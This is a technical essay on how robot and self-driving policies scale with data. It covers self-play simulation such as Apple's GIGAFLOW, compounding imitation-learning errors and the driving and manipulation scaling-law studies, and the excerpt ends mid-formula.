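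It is hard to tell how new such behaviour is. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, presented π0.7, a model that loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team found only two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that in the public recordings a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. The model also failed until a person coached it step by step. Physical Intelligence concedes that nobody can say for certain which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data, but argues that the distinction makes no practical difference.

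That is a fair answer for a household chore. The distinction matters for safety, because a policy that relies on close matches will do well on most rare cases but badly on those with no close match, and the two sides disagree about how many of those there are. The recoveries also happened after harmless mistakes. A robot can try again after dropping a washer, but not after crushing a hand. Generalist itself says improvised behaviour, such as reaching for a falling object, can be a liability.

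### Choosing and generating data

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in a 2025 talk that the company's fleet can supply 500 years of driving every day. Most of it is boring, so the cars save recordings only when certain conditions, called triggers, are met, such as sudden braking, according to notes on the talk published as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. At that rate, a situation that occurs once in a thousand years of driving turns up every two days, and one that occurs once in a million years turns up every five and a half years. The fleet keeps such a rare event only if it sets off a trigger, so a danger that neither the driver nor the software detects may go unrecorded.

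Simulation avoids the wait. In closed-loop simulation, training repeats a short cycle:

1. Engineers load a map and place cars, cyclists and pedestrians on it, copied from a recording or chosen at random.
2. The policy receives what its simulated car would sense and picks an action.
3. The simulator moves everything forward by a fraction of a second, and the other road users respond to what the car did.
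4. After many such steps, the training program scores the outcome and adjusts the policy.

Engineers can now set how often a rare event occurs in simulation. By delaying a pedestrian's step off the kerb by half a second, or making one driver in ten run a red light, they can make a case that arises once in ten million miles occur every few minutes. Replaying a recording is not enough, because the recorded traffic does not react to the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay.

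A *world model* is a simulator that a network has learned. Its developers train it on recordings to predict the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's action. They then give it a starting scene, perhaps with an added hazard, and the model generates what follows as the policy drives. Developers don't have to program how rain looks or how a lorry turns. But the recordings contain few or no examples of rare events, so the model's predictions are least reliable for the events developers most need to simulate. If it wrongly shows cars stopping quickly on ice, the policy will learn to brake late.

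Making a simulator more realistic also makes it slower. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from fast simulators that reduce traffic to boxes and lines, to photorealistic ones that run far too slowly for training on billions of steps. For robot hands, the difficulty is simulating contact, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) says that simulation works well for robots that fly or walk but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects, because grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction that nobody can measure accurately.

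### Apple's self-play experiment

The best evidence that generated data can replace recorded driving comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Apple, trained a driving policy without any human examples in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The policy learned through *self-play*, practising among copies of itself, so the traffic became more skilful as the policy did. One network with three million parameters controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 of them in each of 38,400 simulated worlds. The worlds used 128 variants of eight road maps, made by stretching, shearing and flipping the originals. Each agent had to reach a series of random points, and received the position, size and speed of its neighbours but not their destinations.

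The agents learned by reinforcement learning. The main terms of the reward were these:

| Event | Reward | Weight α in training | Weight α in the long safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or destination | +1 | none | none |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1 × speed in metres per second) | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −α | 0 to 1 | 1 |
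| Harsh acceleration or jerk | −α for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |

Smaller terms encouraged agents to keep to their lane, move forward and avoid reversing. The simulator drew the weights at random for each agent and gave them to the network as an input, so the same network drove some cars cautiously and others recklessly. The researchers also occasionally blinded up to 5 per cent of agents to other vehicles and had up to 10 per cent brake hard for no reason, so near misses occurred without anyone scripting them.

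Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-processor machine. At the team's quoted cloud price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the whole run cost under $8,000. Some skills appeared late. Every agent could reliably merge when an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway only after about 90 million kilometres of training.

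The training method is relevant to the weak-signal argument. As the agents improved, most of the data became uneventful driving, which produced near-zero gradients. This is what one would expect if ordinary examples add less noise once a network has learned them. The team still gained by discarding the roughly 80 per cent of steps whose outcome was close to the network's prediction. Training ran 2.3 times as fast with this filter, and in a smaller comparison the policy trained without it levelled off at a clearly lower score on one of the driving tests.

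The finished policy then beat the best specialised systems on three public benchmarks without training on any of them. On nuPlan, which is built from recorded traffic in four cities, it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the previous best. In a separate long test, 50 agents at a time drove with the cautious settings in the table. They averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, meaning any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco.

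### Is a collision penalty a constraint?

GIGAFLOW had no safety filter, but its simulator uses a hand-written definition of a collision. It treats each road user as a rectangle and tests whether one rectangle has run into another. This is an explicit geometric rule, much like a minimum-distance constraint with the minimum set to zero.

A constraint has to hold at every moment, whereas an agent can offset a penalty with rewards. For a collision at 36 kilometres an hour, the most cautious agent loses 4 points, which it can earn back at four waypoints, and the most reckless agent loses 1 point. The penalty also applies only in training. Afterwards nothing compares the network's actions with the rectangles, so the policy has a learned tendency to avoid collisions but no guarantee of doing so.

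The calculation by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues implies that a penalty of 4 is far too small for accidents this rare. But it assumed that a reckless driver gains something, and in GIGAFLOW a cautious agent probably loses little reward, since it can wait two seconds and still reach its waypoint. The agents could also learn about danger without crashing, because a second network, trained to predict future reward, gave low values to positions where a collision was imminent.

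In the long test, the team also enlarged each vehicle by 10 centimetres on every side in the agents' observations, so that the agents would leave more room. An engineer chose this margin and could change it without retraining the policy. The most impressive figure in the study therefore comes from a learned policy with a small piece of hand-written geometry added, although nothing forced the policy to keep the margin.

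### From simulated roads to real ones

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception, so nobody can yet claim that the policy works in the physical world. Even in simulation, the incident rate depends heavily on who else is driving. In self-play, the GIGAFLOW policy had one incident in roughly 153,000 hours. It was also tested on the Waymax benchmark, which has 44,097 recorded street scenes of 8 seconds each, about 98 hours in all, and uses a simple driving formula to control the other vehicles. The policy had 187 collisions there. The team attributed almost all of them to the benchmark, for instance to cars that swerved into the policy's car or scenes that began with two road users already overlapping, and accepted five as avoidable and the policy's fault. That is about one every 20 hours, nearly 8,000 times the self-play rate.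 Five is a small count and the recorded scenes may be harder than average driving, but the difference is so large that the self-play figure is a poor guide to how the policy would fare among drivers who don't share its habits.

At such low rates, the simulator's own faults also matter. The team found that very rare software bugs, when present, caused most of the remaining incidents, and they repeatedly watched crash videos to find them. Debugging made the simulator more consistent but could not reveal hazards it lacked. Self-play creates encounters that nobody planned, but it cannot produce a sofa on the motorway or a worker holding a stop sign unless someone adds them to the simulation.

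A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to build a similar system for real streets. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two much smaller networks, of about 600,000 parameters each, on a map of their city. The networks scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, where GIGAFLOW had scored between 92 and 99. But the network that crashed less often collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW's policy, after only 57 years of simulated experience.

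The policy did much worse at conduct that the reward did not describe. It stopped in 39 per cent of the 64 scenes where a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it drove over the crossing in front of them in 15 per cent of cases. In 63 scenes where a side road met a main road, the car on the main road gave way more often than the one on the side road, and hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one scene. At some red lights, the car swung into the oncoming lane and passed the light without a penalty, because the simulator drew the stop line across the entering lane only.

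More scale might fix some of this. As Sisask and colleagues note, GIGAFLOW seems to have modelled traffic lights in much the same way, and its policy rarely ran a red light. But who gives way to whom is partly a convention, and copies of one policy can settle on a convention that no human driver follows. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such habits alien. To correct them, they add 30 minutes of recorded human driving to self-play, which they say is 2,500 times less than comparable imitation learning needs. This supports the claim that scaling is feasible, since a little recorded data supplied the human conventions that a great deal of simulation had not.

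Rowe and colleagues brought this approach closer to working with real sensors. They first trained a teacher network by self-play on positions and speeds, in the style of GIGAFLOW. A second network learned to copy the teacher from simple rendered images while controlling all the traffic itself, and they then adapted its vision to real camera images. In a photorealistic simulator, the second network averaged 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for a network of the same design trained on human driving. On scenes rated "extreme", however, it scored 21.6, while the network trained on human driving scored 32.5. Neither network completed much more than half of its routes on average, so the transfer works but is still far from what a public road requires.

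### Rules that get in the way

Kendall told Fortune (2025) that nobody had hand-programmed the speed or lane Wayve's car chooses. Tesla takes the same view and is adapting its camera-only driving network for its humanoid robot, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026).

In Elluswamy's favourite example, a car can drive through a puddle or briefly enter the oncoming lane. A rule against crossing the centre line would forbid entering that lane even when the road is empty, and a list of exceptions would never end. He calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and, according to Teslarati, says that robots trained on human data learn values aligned with those of people. The Tartu team had a related difficulty when they wanted to reward cars for giving way, because they could not come up with a general way to tell whether a car had done so.

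These examples show that good conduct is hard to write down, but they are a weaker argument against explicit physical limits. A rule setting a minimum distance from other vehicles would allow the detour around the puddle when the oncoming lane is empty and block it when a car is close, without needing an exception for puddles. Human recordings also contain speeding and tailgating along with good judgement, so a developer who uses them to teach a system values must still decide which drivers to copy.

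A limit does not lower performance if the best behaviour never comes near it. But a wide margin, set because the sensors are poor, can reduce performance substantially. For example, a robot that must stay 30 centimetres from people cannot hand anyone a cup. Sutton's warning about plateaus applies to such margins when nobody revises them as sensing improves. Waymo prefers data to "brittle human priors" when training its models, but it also uses a separate system to check each planned path against hard physical limits.

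### Learning to drive as people do

If people can learn to drive with tolerable safety through practice, without solving inequalities at the wheel, the reasoning goes, then practice must be enough for some learner. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a roboticist's notes on the 2025 ICRA debate, reports that an audience member asked in the same spirit how much fluid dynamics a bird knows. The roboticist Aude Billard replied that the bird does have a model of it in its brain, in a language other than equations. By her account, a model need not be written by hand, but an engineer would still have to check a model that no one can read.

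The comparison also leaves out most of what a driver has learned. Before the hundred hours of driving lessons, a 17-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has already spent nearly 100,000 hours among solid, moving objects, with a brain that evolution shaped for dealing with them. Developers can respond by pretraining on many kinds of physical data, as Generalist does, so the objection raises the amount a machine needs to learn but doesn't rule out learning as the method.

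People also crash, at the rates given above, so the human example shows at most that learning can reach human crash rates. Drivers are subject to written constraints too. Speed limits, licences and fines work much like GIGAFLOW's penalties, discouraging bad driving without preventing it. A short driving test is acceptable evidence for a human because examiners know how people who pass it usually behave afterwards, but nobody has comparable experience with a new network.

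### The 2025 debate

The organisers of the ICRA debate that Amato and colleagues published assigned the six speakers their sides, and *Will Data Solve Robotics?* notes that all six personally favoured some mixture of the positions. Their speeches are therefore better read as the best available arguments than as a count of expert opinion.

Daniela Rus, assigned to argue for data, said that physics-based models work in controlled settings and fail outside them. Nobody has equations for folding laundry. Her group puts sensors on volunteers as they chop vegetables and pour liquids, to record the slips and recoveries that a programmer would leave out. Animesh Garg, also on the data side, argued that hard tasks need trial and observation before anyone can build a good theory of them. Rus and Tedrake pointed to sailing ships, engines and aeroplanes, which people built before they understood how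 they worked. These examples support the claim that experience can produce working machines, but engineers learned from accidents that killed many people.

On the other side, Billard compared data to teaching, where students need good examples more than they need many. Frank Park objected to the computing power and tedious human labour that large models require, and said that a system that copes with more than 99 per cent of cases can still fail catastrophically in the rest. Leslie Kaelbling treated intelligence as a combination of prior knowledge and data, which makes the dispute about how much of each to use. An audience member then observed that synthetic data comes from a model. In GIGAFLOW, for example, people wrote the equations of motion, the road geometry and the collision test by hand, and the policy learned everything else from them.

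Ken Goldberg, who moderated, accepts that Sutton's trend will eventually produce general-purpose robots and asks when. He estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year's worth. Tesla's fleet would record 100,000 years of driving in 200 days, but Generalist's half a million hours of data come to 57 years, and they record human hands rather than robot motors. In the essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist who used to favour modular planning also expects data to win "eventually", if it is diverse and carefully curated.

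Goldberg proposes putting robots to work now with a mixture of learning and conventional engineering, and letting them collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort parcels. The machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person steps in. A company can collect data on failures this way when a failure only dents a box, but a robot that carries hot oil past a child would need a low failure rate before the company had the data.

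## How failures fall with data in driving experiments

Developers have recorded far more driving than any other robot skill, so driving is the best skill for measuring how failures fall as data grows. Several groups have tried this by training one kind of network on increasingly large sets of human driving. The network gets steadily better at predicting what a human driver would do. When it controls the car, its driving improves less regularly, and in some tests it stops improving early.

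### From small errors to bad driving

Suppose a network's steering leaves a car pointing half a degree to the left. At 20 metres per second, the car drifts 17 centimetres in a second. An open-loop test would start the next prediction from the middle of the lane, where the human driver was. A closed-loop test continues from where the car has drifted, so if the network keeps making the same error, a car with 85 centimetres to spare crosses the lane line after about five seconds. Covariate shift can make the car cross sooner.

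Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert meets. Then

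cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and, at worst, spoils every step after it. A 30-second drive with ten decisions a second has T = 300. If the policy differs from the expert once in 10,000 decisions and each mistake affects only its own step, the added cost is 0.03. Under the bound, the added cost can be as high as 9, or 36 for a drive twice as long.

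This is an upper bound, and a car that recovers easily from small errors will stay far below it. But some problems reach it, so no tighter general bound holds for plain behaviour cloning under these conditions.

Ross and his co-authors also found a way to make the extra cost grow linearly with T in many cases. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), addresses covariate shift by having an expert supply the right actions for situations the policy has reached. After enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly uTε, where ε is now measured on situations the policy itself meets and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A slight drift on an empty road has a small u, since the expert steers back within a few steps. A wrong action that causes a crash can have a u as large as T, which makes the extra cost grow with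 the square of T again. DAgger therefore helps most with errors that leave time to recover.

Both bounds are proportional to ε. If more data halves ε, it halves each bound, whatever the length of the drive. Under this theory, compounding errors make driving worse at every dataset size but do not change the scaling exponent.

### When steering is continuous

The theorem counts any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. This works for a game with a few buttons, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a network will almost never output exactly the expert's angle. ε is then 1 and the bound is useless, however well the network steers.

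For continuous actions the growth can be exponential, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They constructed a family of control problems in which any simple imitator, acting for H steps, does badly on at least one problem:

error when acting ≥ C × the smaller of (1.05ᴴ × ε) and a fixed cap

Here ε is a good method's error on the expert's own recordings, and C is a constant. The multiplier 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and more than two million for 300.

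In these problems, the expert acts smoothly and disturbances to the system die away by themselves, but the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. The recordings fit two different systems equally well, and actions that steady one make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of one such problem, a controller that output nothing and one that output random noise both ended up with smaller errors than every trained policy.

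The proof assumes that the imitator learns from recordings alone, that its actions vary smoothly with the current state and depend on nothing else, and that any randomness is the same in every state. Behaviour cloning with squared error usually produces such a policy. The result does not hold if the learner knows the dynamics, or if the expert's recordings spread widely enough around the usual path.

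Two techniques already common in robotics also avoid the failure in the constructed example. One is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. The other is a diffusion policy, which draws its action from a learned distribution that can have several peaks. Both reduced the error in the simulation. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system may be unstable, narrow recordings can leave any method with exponentially growing error.

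The cap suggests one way driving could stop improving while predictions get better. As long as 1.05ᴴ × ε stays above the cap, reducing ε does not lower the guaranteed minimum error. A developer could collect data for years and watch the prediction error fall, but see no improvement in driving until ε became tiny. Nobody has shown that a real car behaves like the constructed systems, so this is a possible explanation for a plateau, not a forecast.

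### How prediction error falls

In an early experiment at the ride-hailing company Lyft, described in *What data do we need for training an AV motion planner?*, Chen, Platinsky and colleagues (2021) trained a planner on 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of recorded driving. They imitated cheaper sensors by deleting road users beyond a certain distance or angle. For many settings, a planner trained on 100 hours of this poorer data did better than one trained on 10 hours of the full data. They concluded that quantity matters more than quality, and that developers could therefore collect data with much cheaper equipment.

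Later studies used far more data. At the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and the research institute CASIA, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, collected about 4 million demonstrations, or 30,000 hours. Their network takes in camera images and laser scans and outputs a path for the next six seconds. They trained it on between 10,000 and 4 million demonstrations and compared its paths with those of human drivers in 1,300 test recordings. With X as the number of demonstrations, the average distance between the two paths followed

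error ≈ 0.68 × X^(−0.188)

Halving the error therefore takes about 40 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 200,000 times as much. The data grew 400-fold over the whole experiment, and by the formula this reduces the error by about two thirds.

The chipmaker NVIDIA ran a similar test. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained on ten datasets of between 16 and 8,192 hours, recorded in more than ten countries. Their basic network received one image from the front camera, the car's current motion and the next manoeuvre, and it predicted three seconds ahead. Its error fitted a curve with a floor:

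error ≈ floor + B × X^(−0.4)

The exponent is twice Li Auto's, but it applies only to the error above the floor, and little of that was left by 8,192 hours. Naumann and colleagues estimate that cutting the error by a further 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours of data, 3 per cent about 29,000 and 5 per cent about 273,000. According to the same formula, even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7 per cent.

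The floor probably depends more on that network than on driving itself. With a larger image-processing component, the network needed only about 3,000 hours to match what the smaller one had achieved with 8,192. The training task may also matter. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes how the gains from data change when a network also learns to model how the scene develops, instead of learning only from the driver's actions. An exponent or floor measured for one design therefore cannot establish the general limits of scaling.

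Such curves are also unreliable for estimating how much data is needed. NVIDIA's team fitted a curve to the results up to 2,048 hours and used it to forecast results for the two larger datasets. The curve predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192, so it underestimated the data needed by a factor of 1.7 only two doublings beyond the fitted range.

### When the network drives

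Zheng's team tested closed-loop driving in 100 scenes rebuilt as three-dimensional models, so that the simulator could render views for the network when it left the recorded path. The total score weighted safety and efficiency at 25 per cent each, compliance with driving rules at 20 per cent, and comfort and navigation at 15 per cent each. With more data, efficiency and navigation scores rose steadily, while compliance scores rose unevenly. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

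The team suggests that once a path is close to the human's, bringing it even closer seldom affects whether the car hits anything. They attribute the uneven rule-following to the training objective, which contains no driving rules, so the network has to infer what a red light means from pictures and the paths drivers took.

NVIDIA's closed-loop test was narrower, with two highway scenarios and very little traffic. It measured how far the car drove before leaving the road. This distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre, even though prediction error kept falling. Neither a larger planning component nor training images altered to resemble the simulator removed the plateau. Naumann and colleagues partly blame covariate shift and recommend adding examples of recovery from near-failures, as DAgger does.

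Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo reached a more hopeful result in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers to train 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The models predict how up to eight road users will move, given their positions and speeds, the map and the traffic lights. The team then briefly trained the models to plan a route for one car and ran them in 30-second simulated scenarios. The number of failed scenarios fell towards a constant, following a power law in the computation spent on training.

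| Study | Closed-loop test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 100 reconstructed scenes | Safety, efficiency, rules, comfort and navigation | Safety gains slow between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations |
| Naumann and colleagues | Two quiet highway scenarios | Distance before leaving the road | No gain beyond 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 30-second scenarios chosen for interest and variety | Collisions, and progress well above or below the human's | Failures fall as a power of computation, towards a constant |

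### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. A Waymo scenario fails if the car causes a collision, gets much further along its route than the human driver did, or falls far short of where the human got. The last two conditions measure how well the car keeps the human's pace. Li Auto's efficiency and navigation scores depend on similar things, and they also rose steadily with data. Both studies may therefore show the same pattern, with progress along the route improving smoothly and safety less smoothly. Waymo's published count combines the three kinds of failure, so it can't be used to check this.

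The constant in Waymo's curve is hard to interpret for the same reason. The same driver might wait for a larger gap one day and take the first one another day, so even a perfect planner would sometimes differ enough from the recording to fail. The combined failure count could therefore level off above zero without collisions doing so. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that limited data, overlapping training examples and sparse information about each scene also contribute to the constant.

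Improvements are also easy to miss when there are few test scenes. If a network fails in five of 100 scenes and more data then halves its true failure rate, the next test will show two or three failures on average, but chance alone changes such small counts by about two. Waymo selected difficult and varied scenarios, which produce more failures to count, but the resulting failure rate does not describe ordinary roads.

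The networks also take different inputs. Li Auto's and NVIDIA's must interpret images, which may look unfamiliar when the car strays or when a simulator draws them, while Waymo's planner receives positions directly. Ten times a second, Waymo's planner generates 128 possible plans and selects one that lies close to the others, with an adjustable preference for making progress. It builds each plan from a fixed list of small movements, which Waymo's researchers suspect may limit compounding errors. But Simchowitz and colleagues point out that rounding an action to the nearest item on a list leaves an error that can itself compound.

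Waymo also covered a larger range of data, with about 15 times as many hours as Li Auto and 55 times as many as NVIDIA, and it increased model size along with the data. For a tenfold increase in computation, the best model was about four times as large and trained on nearly three times as many examples. The curve therefore shows the combined effect of model size and data, so a developer cannot use it to predict what more recordings alone would achieve.

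Baniodeh and colleagues say their results conflict with earlier work because most of it compared networks of different designs, whereas they changed only the scale. That is a fair criticism of those comparisons, but it does not apply to Li Auto or NVIDIA, which each kept the design fixed and varied the data. Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that their computing budgets, which spanned little more than a factor of a hundred, covered too short a range to establish a power law for distance errors or closed-loop failures. A parabola fitted their distance errors better than a power law did.

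Two later summaries overstate how regularly closed-loop performance improves with data. Waymo's researchers say the Li Auto study found a power law in both kinds of test, but Zheng and colleagues, who conducted that study, say explicitly that their closed-loop results did not follow one. *DriveVLA-W0* lists the NVIDIA study as showing steady closed-loop gains, but that study reported a plateau.

### Copying compared with practice

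If covariate shift causes the plateaus, a network that practises driving should keep improving for longer than one that only copies, because it learns from the situations its own mistakes create. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained small networks on the same nine-second recorded traffic scenes, some by behaviour cloning and others by reinforcement learning in a simulator that started from those scenes. They tested both kinds on unseen scenes in the same simulator.

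With 100 training scenes, the cloned network collided with another vehicle in 18.3 per cent of test runs. The rate fell to 7.3 per cent with 5,000 scenes and was the same with 80,000. The network trained by reinforcement learning started at 9.1 per cent and reached 2.3 per cent with 10,000 scenes, the most it received. It also reached its destination in 99 per cent of runs, compared with 59 per cent for the cloned network with all 80,000 scenes.

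This result fits the covariate-shift explanation and supports the case for generating experience in simulation. However, it does not cleanly measure the value of data, because the amount of practice grew along with the variety of scenes, from 100 million steps with the smallest set to a billion with the largest. The reinforcement learner was also tested in the simulator it had trained in, which gave it an advantage. Collisions in 2.3 per cent of nine-second runs still mean about one every six and a half minutes of driving.

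Jeon's team also looked for the cause of the remaining collisions. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from a network's internal activity where nearby vehicles would be a few seconds later. If the probe is accurate, the network contains that information. In runs that ended in a collision, the signal for the area around the car became strong only in about the last second, too late to avoid the crash. This was clearest for the cloned network, because the other network crashed too rarely to give much evidence.

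More data helped both networks ignore distant vehicles, but they did not reliably distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. Both also drove worse when the researchers removed all other vehicles from a scene, which should have made driving easier. They had apparently learned to use surrounding traffic as a cue for where to drive. More data reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

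The researchers then altered the networks' internal predictions directly, either making another vehicle appear to be heading into the car's path or correcting a wrong prediction. The planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the cloned network and 37 of 58 for the other, and the new path was often safer. Better prediction of the one vehicle that matters could therefore prevent some collisions, but a training objective that averages over all traffic gives that vehicle little weight.

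### Adding rare cases on purpose

Developers can try to improve how a network handles a particular situation by finding more recordings of it. Zheng's team tried this with two types of scenario on which their network did badly. They increased the share of these types while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations.

| Scenario type | Number of demonstrations | Cut in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
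| Changing lanes towards a side road | 4,972 → 7,218 → 21,836 | 9.7%, then 32.9% |
| Joining a highway from a side road | 643 → 1,485 → 2,569 | 16.9%, then 22.8% |

The team calls the two steps doubling and quadrupling, although the first increased one type by 45 per cent and the other by 131 per cent. Both cuts are relative to the starting error.

For the highway scenario, 1,926 extra demonstrations reduced the error by 22.8 per cent. If the formula for the whole dataset also held for this scenario, achieving the same reduction through indiscriminate collection would take about four times as much data, or another 6 million demonstrations, which is about 3,000 times as many as targeted collection needed. The coverage argument assumes that data arrive at the frequencies of ordinary traffic, and this result shows how much a developer can gain by changing those frequencies. The result also bears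 on the weak-signal argument, because the network learned from the highway demonstrations even though they made up only about one in 800 after the increase.

These scenarios were uncommon, but ordinary enough that the team could find them automatically from maps, navigation data and the car's movements. The same search would not find a sofa on the motorway. The team measured the benefit only in open loop, so it is unknown whether the car would have had fewer accidents. They also report results only for the two scenario types that gained demonstrations, not for those that lost some to make room.

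In another experiment the team trained the network without any examples of two types of scenario, waiting to turn and steering round an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 demonstrations of other scenarios, its errors on these two types were clearly larger than on similar types it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap had nearly closed, and the network did better on the highway obstacle than on some familiar types. It had seen fast driving and slow steering round obstacles separately, and could evidently combine them. This contradicts the premise that a policy handles only situations like those in its training data, at least for prediction error and for new combinations of familiar parts.

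Choosing data by hand becomes impractical when there are many kinds of scene and many aims. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, automate the choice. They divide the available recordings into groups, for instance by city, and run small training trials to estimate how much the driving score rises as they add n clips from each group:

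gain ≈ a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here a is the most that a group can contribute, and τ determines how quickly its benefit runs out. The method then adds one clip at a time from whichever group has the largest predicted gain. Suppose Boston has a = 10 and τ = 1,000, while Las Vegas has a = 4 and τ = 100. The first clip from Las Vegas would add about 0.04 points and the first from Boston 0.01, so the method starts with Las Vegas. After about 140 clips, another from Las Vegas would add less than 0.01, so the method switches to Boston.

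The selected data matched the full dataset's performance with 42 per cent fewer clips. The datasets were small, with about 4,600 ten-second clips in one and 32,500 in the other. The score combines nine measures, including collisions, progress and comfort, so we cannot tell from it how many collisions the selection prevented. A danger that never appears in the trial runs or the test adds nothing to a group's estimated value, so the method does not target clips that contain it.

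Developers can also train models on drivers they only observe. Waymo's researchers trained models on the movements of other road users around their cars, leaving out the cars' own movements, and the models still learned to predict how the cars would drive. Ten miles of observed driving improved the predictions as much as two or three miles of the cars' own driving. However, all the observations came from Waymo's own sensors, and the comparison used prediction error.

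### The curve nobody has measured

None of these studies reports how serious crashes per mile change with the amount of training data. They measure scores, failed scenarios, collisions in short clips and distances between paths. When they count collisions, they do not distinguish a scraped bumper from a pedestrian hit at speed.

Crash rates are difficult to measure because crashes are rare. A 30-second scenario at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 400 metres. At the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, there would be one crash in roughly two million scenarios. A research team would need to run many times that number to estimate the rate, and would have to repeat the test for every size of dataset. Testing only dangerous scenarios takes fewer runs, but to convert the results into crashes per kilometre, the team must know how often each scenario occurs on real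 roads.

Extending the existing curves, which are fitted to frequent failures, gives little idea of how much data it would take to remove rare ones. At 40 kilometres an hour, the better network in Jeon's experiment would drive a little over four kilometres between collisions, so it would need to improve about 200,000-fold to match American drivers. That would take about 40 billion times as much data with a scaling exponent of 0.5, and about 18 trillion times as much with an exponent of 0.4. An error of 0.1 in the exponent therefore changes the answer more than 400-fold, and none of these studies measures the exponent for collisions that precisely. The target may still be within reach, since Apple's self-play policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in its own simulator.

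Companies with large driverless fleets drive enough miles to measure their rate of serious crashes directly. But to measure how that rate depends on the amount of training data, a company would also have to operate cars whose driving software was trained on less data, while keeping the sensors, maps and other software the same.

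## How failures fall with data in robot manipulation

Researchers can fairly easily train the same robot arm on different amounts of data and let each version act hundreds of times, because most of its failures hurt nobody. Studies of manipulation can therefore measure closed-loop success directly and fit curves to it, which is impractical with cars.

### Variety before repetition

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that a policy's performance with new objects and in new places improved as a power of the number of objects and places in its training data. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that variety mattered far more than extra demonstrations in the same setting. This fits the coverage argument, since another recording of the same mug in the same kitchen adds no new kind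 of situation.

Walking robots have the same problem. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Fauna Robotics had a robot that could cross almost any surface but tripped on one high-friction, textured carpet. The team responded by buying a bunch of carpets.

In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether a power law is the right curve. Their robot arm throws away a named piece of rubbish, or fetches a named drink, from among similar items. A detector draws a box around the named object in the camera image, and the policy learns to handle whatever is in the box. The team trained 76 policies, each on one to 16 kinds of object. They then ran 480 trials of each policy in an unfamiliar place, with 16 objects that were not in its training data. The score combined the arm's speed with the stages of the task it completed.

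Let Y be the gap between a policy's score and a perfect one, and X the number of kinds of object in training. A power law gave

Y ≈ β × X⁻ᵃ

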